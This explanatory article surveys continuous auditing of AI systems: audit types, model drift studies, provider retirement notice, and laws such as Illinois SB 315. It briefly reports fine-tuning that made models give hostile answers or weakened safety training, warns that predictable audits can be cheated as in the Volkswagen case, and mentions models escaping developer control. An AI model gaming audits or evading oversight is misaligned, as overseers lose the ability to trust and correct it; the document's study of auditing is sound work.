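# Continuous auditing of AI systems: schedules, monitoring, working relationships and cost

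## What an AI audit is and what makes it continuous

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. Continuous auditing lasts as long as the system is in use and combines scheduled audits, reviews triggered by particular events, and automated checks in between. Accounting researchers developed the idea in the late 1980s, and it was first defined for AI in 2022. It applies to ordinary decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and to the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents.

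An auditor usually deals with two kinds of organisation: developers, which train a model and control changes to it, and deployers, which use a model in their own products or decisions, often without any control over it. If a software firm trains a model that ranks job applications and sells it to a supermarket chain, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. If the firm had built its tool on a language model rented from a large AI company, it would also be a deployer, exposed to that company's decisions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning and could object only through a Google Form.

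The boundary between the two roles is unclear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's abilities, for example by training it further or giving it new tools, even if another company trained the original. The paper's proposal covers "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the best available.

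### Audits, evaluations and monitoring

An evaluation is a test of a model. For example, an engineer might run ten thousand old applications through the ranking tool and count how often men and women land in the top tenth. An audit may start from those counts, but the auditor also has to check whether the test was sound, compare the result with a requirement, look at records, talk to staff, and then reach a verdict. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring organisations as well as models, and their audits combine evaluation with "verification", which means confirming that a specific claim is true. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also requires that the auditor have formal access to the system and that the audit end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on.

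Much of what is called AI auditing would not meet those conditions. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that examined how AI components work together as a system. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also note that independent oversight, a standard requirement in aerospace, is often missing from exercises labelled AI audits.

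The criteria need to be fixed before the audit, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. American courts have used this tool to predict reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than other defendants, and called it discriminatory. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data when they start from different definitions of fairness. Repeating an audit every month without first fixing the criteria would not settle such a dispute.

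Monitoring is the regular measurement of a running system, usually by whoever operates it. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), drawing on guidance for internal auditors, describes it as a tool that management uses to check whether its own controls work. Auditors can use the same technology. For example, the supermarket's personnel department is monitoring when it looks at a weekly chart of selection rates. An auditor adds very little by taking that chart on trust, but can use it as audit evidence after checking how it was produced and comparing it with a requirement.

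### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify audits by the examiner's relationship to the organization being examined. In a first-party audit, the software firm's own internal audit staff examine the ranking tool. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe how such a team keeps some distance from the people it examines by reporting directly to the board. In a second-party audit, the supermarket chain examines the firm as its supplier. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the firm conducts the examination.

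ISO (2025), the international standards body, makes roughly these distinctions in the draft of its auditing guideline, which defines a second-party audit as one that an organisation conducts on its external providers. (The final edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), came out in May 2026.) Not all writers on AI use the terms this way. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts a consultancy that the software firm hires as a second party, and only an organisation with no contract with the firm as a third party. An outside audit that the firm pays for could therefore be called second-party or third-party depending on the definition, so anyone who relies on the label needs to know who hired the auditor.

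What an auditor can see also depends on who the auditor is. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can see everything, including the training data and the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Grey-box access is in between and might include internal logs or a model's written reasoning. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access.

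Internal auditors can see the most, but outsiders have little reason to believe them. Brundage and colleagues argue that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give credible assurance, and they want third parties to have much deeper access. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists. The tension between access and independence is sharper in continuous auditing than in a single audit, because the auditor needs access repeatedly.

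### What an auditor can examine at each stage

An AI system passes through design, training, release, operation, updates and retirement, and each stage produces different evidence. Most of the tests below come from a list that Gomez and colleagues wrote for frontier developers, but many also apply to a hiring tool.

At the design stage there is no model to test, so the auditor reads documents that set out the system's purpose and the risks its makers will accept, along with the minutes of the meetings where they decided these things. The auditor can also look for a documented case in which the company's safety rules stopped or changed a decision. If there is none, the rules may have no real effect, or the company may never have come near the limits they set.

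Training produces records of where the data came from, what the developer filtered out and who changed the code. An auditor can try to trace a worrying output back to its source in the data, or search the code history for changes that nobody authorised. For the ranking tool, the obvious records to ask for are early test results broken down by sex, age and ethnicity, and proof that someone dealt with the problems those tests revealed.

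Around release, the auditor reviews the results of evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For frontier models, the auditor may need a version with few safeguards, because refusals of dangerous requests can mask what a model is able to do. The auditor must also compare cryptographic fingerprints of the tested and shipped weights to confirm that the company shipped the model it tested.

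Once the system is in operation, the auditor can examine usage logs, complaints and incident reports. Near misses deserve attention as well as failures, because a blocked attack reveals something about both the attacker and the defence. The auditor can also check whether an incident led to any change in the model or the controls. This works only if the logs still exist. Gomez and colleagues give a made-up but plausible audit finding in which a company's routine deletion had purged the key data before investigators arrived.

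That list has no separate stage for updates, although they are the main reason to audit more than once. An auditor can compare the new version with the old one, rerun earlier tests and read the record of what changed and why. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that developers often have to correct a deployed model quickly, with no time for full retraining. Such a quick fix needs its own check because it may change behaviour that the last audit covered.

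Retirement gets even less attention. Gomez and colleagues' list ends with monitoring after deployment. An auditor could at least check whether deployers received notice, whether the old model is still reachable through a forgotten connection, and whether the company kept the records that a rejected job applicant might need to bring a complaint.

### From transactions to models

Continuous auditing began in accounting. A company might require a second signature on any payment above a certain sum. Auditors traditionally tested such a rule by checking a sample of past payments. As companies moved their books into databases, this kind of testing became harder because there was less paper to inspect, and less necessary because software could check payments as they happened.

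Groomer and Murthy, in *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018), proposed building the auditor's test into the accounting program. Their "embedded audit modules" were sections of code that captured information of interest to an auditor as the program ran, and the auditor could query the stored information through a separate interface. Engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a different kind of system for the company's internal auditors. It measured large paperless systems and collected the key figures on the auditor's workstation. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989) introduced it, and Vasarhelyi and Halper described it further in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018).

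Three decades later, Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for research connecting this tradition to the auditing of AI and found no established literature. They defined continuous auditing of AI as a real-time or near-real-time electronic support system for auditors that "continuously and automatically audits an AI ..." for consistency with relevant norms and standards. This narrow definition covers the software but not the interviews, document reviews or auditor's judgement.

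They then scored existing frameworks and tools for AI auditing, one point for each of six properties:

- operation in (nearly) real time
- regular repetition
- data collection
- automation
- criteria fixed in advance
- a legal requirement behind the audit

A score of five or six points meant high suitability, and about one in five reached it. The paper's text gives the count as seven out of 35, while its scoring table lists eight out of 38. Several of the top scorers were general guidance from public bodies, such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, and included no software that an auditor could run.

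The scoring was, if anything, generous, because all six properties carried equal weight. The paper concludes that only automation, real-time operation and repetition make an audit continuous, and that traditional audits share the other three properties. Only eight of the 38 entries in the table meet the criterion of regular repetition, and two of the eight highest-scoring entries do not meet it.

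Minkkinen and colleagues also draw no firm line between auditing and management's own monitoring. They describe continuous auditing as turning the audit of past events into something close to real-time monitoring, and they expect it to suit internal auditors best because it needs constant access. The closest they come to a division of labour is the "three lines of defence", a corporate governance model in which operational managers, risk specialists and internal auditors each check the work in turn. However, they raise it to address a different question, who audits the automated auditor. Their main advice is to keep the auditing software simple and transparent, so that people can check it more easily than the AI system it audits.

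They were also right that accounting tools would need adapting. A single payment can break a rule, but a single rejected applicant proves almost nothing about whether a hiring tool is fair, because the pattern appears only over many decisions. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore treat auditing deployed AI as a statistical problem, in which the auditor estimates the risk that a system is violating a requirement from data that may be noisy, incomplete or late. For example, the supermarket chain will not know for months whether the people it hired are good at the job, and it will never know about most of those it turned away.

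The 2022 survey is best treated as a starting point. It appeared about two months before ChatGPT, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and many of the tools it scored were fairness toolkits. Since then, ETSI, a European standards body, has written a specification for continuous auditing of AI, and the idea of continuous auditing has widened from a piece of software to a programme of work.

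### Deep audits, event reviews and automated checks

That programme has three components, which Brundage and colleagues describe. A deep audit is a broad, scheduled examination of documents, interviews and tests, typically held once or twice a year. Auditors use it to judge things like governance and safety culture. An event review is narrower and follows an event such as the release of a new model version or a serious incident. Automated checks for changes in a system's behaviour or settings run continuously or at short intervals. The proposal is to match each component to how fast its subject changes, with one lead auditor responsible for combining the evidence.

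"Continuous" therefore describes the coverage as a whole. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, makes explicit that continuous coverage does not require rerunning every test all the time. The components also depend on one another. Automated checks are fast, but they cover only what somebody thought to build in, and they cannot replace an interview with a worried engineer. In a deep audit, auditors can hold that interview and find out whether the automated checks still measure anything useful, but they may do so eleven months too late.

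In the supermarket's case, a deep audit in January might examine the ranking tool, the firm's records and the way recruiters use the scores. In May the firm installs a new model, and the auditor carries out an event review to test whether January's conclusion still holds. In August an automated check finds that the share of applicants over fifty who reach an interview has dropped. The check cannot explain the drop and nobody has announced a change, so the auditor opens another event review, starting with whether the model or the pool of applicants has changed.

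## How audit results go out of date

A system needs more than one audit if something the first audit relied on can change while people still depend on the result. A tool built on a language model that another company serves almost always needs repeat audits, because that company decides when to alter or retire the model. An organisation that runs its own unchanging model has a better case for a single audit, but only if the people and data around the model also stay much the same.

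### What can change after an audit

Retraining is the most obvious cause, and it can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the new training. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, reviews experiments that show this. In some, researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure computer code, and it began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. In others, even fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training. So if the software firm in the supermarket example retrains its ranking tool to read Polish CVs, the auditor can't assume that only the results for Polish applicants have changed.

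Prompts, tools and settings can change without retraining. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator adds to every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X. The official explanations were a rogue employee in two cases and a bad update in the third. A new tool can also change what a system does. If the software firm lets its ranking tool search the web for applicants, the tool starts to use information that the audit never covered.

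An audit that tests a system under only one setting can miss a decline in its behaviour. One of the two small models in Kaplan's own experiments can reason step by step before it answers. Kaplan trained copies of it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested how they handled things like harmful requests and human oversight. With reasoning switched on, a copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. Operators sometimes turn reasoning off to save time and money, and could end up running a system that passed its audit with reasoning on but would have failed with it off. Because Kaplan caused the drift on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often it happens in commercial products.

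The inputs and users can also change while the model stays the same. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people adapt to a system's outputs and find unplanned uses for it, and they give Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example. In the supermarket's case, a factory closure might bring in hundreds of older applicants, or recruiters who used to read the whole ranked list might start reading only the top ten. Either change could alter who gets hired.

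The remaining causes are changes made by the provider, the company that serves a model to customers, which is usually the developer but can be a separate hosting company. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but its behaviour shifts because the provider changes the hardware, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or retires the model behind the name, or redirects requests to another model. For example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026.

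Both kinds happen in practice, and outsiders often can't tell them apart. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT models respond to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared the results with an earlier run of the same 14 conversation starters. In August 2025, the version of ChatGPT-5 that OpenAI offered to software developers showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the version with the same name showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o barely changed between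 the two runs, so a fault in the test is an unlikely explanation. The name of the ChatGPT-5 version ended in "latest". The model behind such a name can change, so an audit applies only to the model in use on the day of the test.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) first drew wide attention to the problem. It compared answers to the same questions from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

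Some of these figures make the decline look worse than it was. Half of the numbers in the first test were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, so it was right about half the time. It had stopped working through the steps the question asked for. In the programming test, the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the programs passed, which was better than in March. But the marks would have broken a product that ran the code directly, so its auditor would have been right to withdraw an earlier pass.

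They also checked how much of the change was noise. When they ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 3% of its answers differed for the March version and 7% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed.

People who cite the study often miss that OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate models. Chauvin and colleagues point out that they were explicitly not the same version. The results therefore illustrate what happens when a familiar name is reassigned to a new model, and are not evidence that a model drifts while its version stays fixed. Not every study found large changes, either. An earlier project, ChatLog, tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were below 5%.

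### One audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini tested this more directly by auditing several models and repeating the same audit a year later. In each request, Facchini told the model to act as an experienced venture capitalist, gave it a short pitch for a language-learning app with the founder's name and university, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. The founders differed only in their university and their name, which signalled their gender and one of six origins. Half had attended an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and half a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

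Facchini tested each of 216 combinations of name and university 25 times, so every run of a model on one pitch took 5,400 requests. The runs took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, and totalled 248,400 requests to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. The main measure was the "elite premium", the extra money that went to founders from elite universities. Facchini used this premium because it was large and common enough to track, and doesn't claim that it is unfair.

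By September 2026, only one of the four models from the first audit was still available in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the hosting service Facchini had used to reach it. OpenAI still served GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, but a month later it announced it would shut the model down in January 2027.

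Study 1 therefore compares GPT-4.1 with itself. The figures below are Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Effect on the amount invested by GPT-4.1 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university rather than non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder rather than male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
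| French name rather than white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university rather than American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university rather than American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite premium shrank by about a fifth and the premium for French names disappeared. Across all nine measured effects, a change this large would arise by chance about once in 200 tries (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed Facchini's strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names, rather than the 5,400 replies, as the sample. An auditor could have reported that the model's pattern of bias had changed, but could not have said with confidence which biases had grown or shrunk.

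The October run is some evidence that the yearly change was more than noise, since most of the effects moved much less in five weeks than in the year before. But it is only one repeat, so the normal variation between runs is still unknown.

Whether a change of this size matters depends on the audit's criteria. If the pass mark had been an elite premium below 0.2, GPT-4.1 would have failed on all three dates, so the verdict in the 2025 report would still have been correct even though its figure was out of date.

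### Replacement models and other pitches

In Study 2, Facchini compared the four original models with the replacements that their developers offered a year later. The overall pattern of bias differed in all four pairs. DeepSeek's 2025 model, for example, funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its replacement funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who tracked only the sums paid to funded founders would have recorded a big improvement and missed the increased bias in decisions about whether to invest.

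Whether a gap has grown or shrunk between models can also depend on how it is measured. Mistral's elite premium more than doubled in Cohen's d, from 0.23 to 0.51, but fell slightly in euros, from about €24,000 to €20,000. Cohen's d divides the gap by the spread of the amounts, and the new model's amounts were much less spread out.

Facchini also ran the newer models twice, five weeks apart. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the model's name hadn't changed. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, so with a maximum of 0.2 it would have failed in September and passed in October. Facchini treats GPT-5.6 Sol's change as instability rather than drift, because its premium had also varied widely within the September run. That's a fair reading, but instability would also make a certificate based on one run unreliable.

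Study 3 tested whether the elite premium was specific to the language-learning pitch. Six models judged six different businesses, and the premium appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, with an average of 0.49. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of the other five models, though, the premium was between 1.6 and 2.7 times as large for one pitch as for another, so an audit that uses a single pitch gives a poor estimate of the overall size of the bias.

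The three studies have limits. They cover one imaginary task, and only one model was available for the comparison under an unchanged name. Facchini's software didn't record which model answered each request in 2025, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives from then, so Facchini identifies the 2025 model from the code that sent the requests. Even if OpenAI served the model named, Facchini can't tell whether it changed the way it served GPT-4.1 or quietly substituted another model. Facchini also worked out the theory, and three of the four hypotheses, after collecting the first two rounds of data, so Studies 1 and 2 are consistent with the theory but don't test it independently. No statistics are needed to establish what happened to the four original models, however, and that alone rules out relying on a year-old audit of a rented model without checking that the model still exists.

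### Why a bias can outlast its measurement

The elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Facchini's explanation is that developers train their models on similar data, including records of investors who favoured elite graduates. Each new model picks up the same tendency, but how strong it is and where in the decision it appears depend on the model's details.

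Facchini uses this to build a classification with two dimensions. The first is whether a property belongs to a single model or a whole class of models. The second is whether the organisation that has to answer for the system controls changes, or someone else does.

Suppose an audit finds that the ranking tool misreads career breaks, and that this flaw is specific to the model inside it. If the software firm trained and runs the model itself, the finding holds until the firm changes something, and the firm will know when it does. If the firm rents the model, the flaw could disappear or get worse without anyone at the firm knowing. An audit might also find a preference for graduates of famous universities, which most language models share. That finding will probably still be broadly true after a change of model, but the size of the preference will have to be measured again, and a firm that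 rents its model may not know that the model has changed.

Facchini's data cover only the last of these situations, a shared bias in rented models, and the rest of the scheme is untested. Auditors will also find it hard to know in advance which properties a whole class shares. In 2025 GPT-4.1's premium for French names looked about as solid as many of the other effects, but a year later it had disappeared. An auditor can find out which properties are shared only by testing several models over time, which requires more than one audit.

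### How much notice providers give

Retirement would be a smaller problem if deployers had plenty of time to arrange a new audit. In October 2026, Facchini read the public documentation and contracts of the five developers and Together AI and collected 43 relevant passages. The table compares the companies' stated minimum notice for retiring a generally available model with what happened to the models in the study.

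| Provider | Stated minimum notice | Model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months (3 for specialised variants) | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks (3 days for redirects) | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is documented |
| Google | none for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3½ months |

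OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice that their policies promised. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and other notices have met the stated minimum. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5.1 and two other models. In November, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5 with the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises.

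Notice can be much shorter for particular products. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records two months' notice for a coding model in late 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice that it was removing GPT-4o and several other models (OpenAI, 2026), though companies that used those models through their own software kept access for the time being.

When OpenAI retires a model, customers' fine-tuned versions of it shut down on the same date. A firm that had paid to train and audit its own version would lose both investments.

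None of these notice periods is a contractual right. Every contract that Facchini read let the provider change or discontinue the service, and none guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable. The notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can rewrite at any time, although large customers may negotiate better terms privately. Even the longest notice period is only six months, while an employer in New York City may rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for a year.

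Notice periods apply to model retirement but not to version drift. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that a fixed version will stay the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. On 1 July 2026 it returned Fable 5 to service with the same weights and a new safety filter. Deployers can plan for a published retirement date, but they usually have to detect version drift themselves.

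### The case for a single audit

Auditing costs money and takes up the time of people who could be fixing problems, so repeating an audit needs a reason. If an organisation holds a model's weights, runs it on its own machines and never updates it, a second audit may find nothing new. Facchini accepts that a traditional one-off audit works for models of this kind. Behaviour can also stay much the same after an update. Facchini cites a study by Chen, Kirshner and co-authors in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers to tests of 18 managerial biases.

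This argument holds for the frozen model itself, but the model is only one part of a system. Facchini cites other research which found that models that were fair at launch could become unfair in use. For the ranking tool, somebody would still have to check whether the applicants, the job requirements and the recruiters' habits resembled those in the original audit. If they do, the original conclusion can stand, and this check takes much less work than a full audit.

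Many deployers hope to get the same stability from a rented model by pinning it, which means requesting a dated version that the provider promises not to change. The evidence that this works is mixed. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes that they had not been told about, or a little under one per service per year. They found none on OpenAI's 19 services, where the average rate would have produced about six, so pinning a model with its developer seems to give some protection.

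The choice of host may matter more than the choice of model. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which might seem the safest to rely on. Leshin and colleagues monitored one such model, Kimi K2, at several hosts in November 2025. It was completely stable when hosted by Moonshot, its developer, but nearly every check at another host, DeepInfra, detected a change. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

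The clean record of OpenAI's services in Chauvin and colleagues' tracking could be consistent with Facchini's finding that GPT-4.1 changed under a pinned name. The tracking ended in 2025, while Facchini's comparison runs to September 2026. Chauvin and colleagues also compared each day's responses with the previous day's and counted only large jumps, so they could have missed a slow drift. Even a detected change may have no effect on the property an auditor cares about. Pinning is worth doing because it removes the most common source of surprise, but it lasts only until the provider retires the version, and deployers still need to check for changes.

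Facchini offers another way to avoid endless repetition, which is to audit a whole class of models for biases they share. Given the elite premium, for example, anyone choosing a language model to screen founders in 2026 could have expected it to favour elite graduates before running a single test. But a regulator with a numerical limit needs to know the size of the effect in the model in use, and class-level evidence can't establish that. It would also have given the wrong impression of GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed no detectable premium for some pitches. And Facchini had to run the audit three times to learn that the premium persisted. A class-level audit helps later auditors decide where to look, which may make the next audit cheaper, but somebody has to keep adding new models to it.

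The most serious objection to repeated audits is that they turn into paperwork. Staff rerun the same test each year, file the same form and stop asking whether the test still measures anything important. A yearly check of only the sums would have missed the shift in DeepSeek's bias. Predictable tests are also easier to cheat. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road.

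This is a good argument against mechanically repeating a fixed test, but a weaker one against repeating audits, because a single audit with the wrong measure would also have missed DeepSeek's shift. It makes more sense to spend the effort where something has changed and to let the auditor choose new tests. An event review after a model replacement will often be more useful than another deep audit on the anniversary of the first.

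### Deciding whether one audit is enough

An organisation can answer the question for a particular system in five steps:

1. List what the audit result depends on, including the model version, the host, prompts, tools, settings, the kinds of input and the people who use the output.
2. Find out who can change each item. If an outside company can change or retire the model, plan for more than one audit and note any retirement date it has published.
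3. If the organisation controls the model itself, and the inputs and users are stable, let the first audit stand. Have someone confirm from time to time that nothing on the list has changed.
4. When something does change, ask whether it could reverse the verdict or only shift a number. If it could reverse the verdict, or nobody can tell, audit the affected part again before relying on the old result.
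5. If a wrong verdict could do serious harm and changes are hard to see from outside, repeat the audit at set intervals even when nobody has reported a change.

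## How often laws, standards and pledges require audits

Laws and standards that set a minimum audit frequency usually set it at once a year. New York City requires annual audits of hiring tools, the European Union requires them of very large online platforms, and Illinois will require them of the biggest AI developers from 2028. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, also involves an audit every year. Six American companies have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but their published deadlines don't include a date for finishing an audit or an interval for repeating it.

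The table covers only rules and pledges under which someone other than the company's staff conducts an audit. Many rules that people loosely call audit requirements only require a company to monitor its own system, review its own documents or publish something. Those rules appear later.

| Rule or pledge | Who it covers | What the auditor examines | How often | From | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
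| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies using automated hiring or promotion tools | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Within the year before use | July 2023 | The public, in summary |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Compliance with the Act's duties | At least yearly | August 2023 for the first group | Regulators, and the public with redactions |
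| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that choose certification | The system for managing AI | Yearly, with a full audit every three years | Date of certification | The organisation; outsiders usually see only the certificate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, disclosures and internal controls | Yearly | January 2028 | State officials and the public, with redactions |
| EU AI Act certificates | High-risk systems that need an outside body's approval | Quality management | "Periodic", no fixed interval | December 2027 or August 2028 | The company and the certifying body |
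| White House accord | Six AI companies | Internal safety controls | No interval | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | A committee of each company's board |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York have similar safety and transparency laws, but those laws do not require audits.

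The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The supermarket and the software firm that makes its ranking tool would both be exempt, however many people the tool affects.

The auditor checks the developer's compliance with one section of the Act, which mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An incident counts only if the model contributed to it in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

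The Act lists the topics that a framework must cover but lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards. The auditor therefore checks the company largely against its own rules, and a developer that promises less can pass more easily. Two developers could get good reports while accepting very different levels of risk. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. This assessment may be more useful than the verdict on compliance.

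The audit does not cover the Act's rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor could therefore find a developer in substantial compliance without looking at how it handled either. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

Illinois requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after the company first passes the thresholds if that is later. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could therefore hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish nothing until well into 2029. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor who began work in January 2028 would have almost no record of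 compliance with the Illinois rules to examine.

The Act is stricter about independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to technical expertise in frontier safety, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The report must explain the methods and list the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

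Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may make them work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention testing the model or interviewing staff, so auditors would have to negotiate either one or argue that the general wording covers it.

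The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. If either office asks to see the report, the developer may make the same redactions. It must keep the full version for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

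Only the attorney general can enforce the audit duty, by suing for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. A bad report brings no penalty in itself, but a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and an auditor's account of how it did so would be useful evidence.

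### Bills in Congress and other states

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would extend a similar duty to the whole country. It would require large frontier developers to have an independent compliance audit every year, according to a section-by-section summary (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. An under secretary could later raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, so fewer companies would need an audit.

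The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft came out on 4 June 2026 and called for audits twice a year. If that account is right, the sponsors halved the audit frequency in seven weeks.

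Progress since then has been slow. The legislative tracker LegiScan lists the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two committees (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, was pressing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 15 September, OpenAI backed the audit requirement, its first support for a federal audit mandate (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor. By the end of the month, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed legislation, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety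 commitments* (Duball, 2026).

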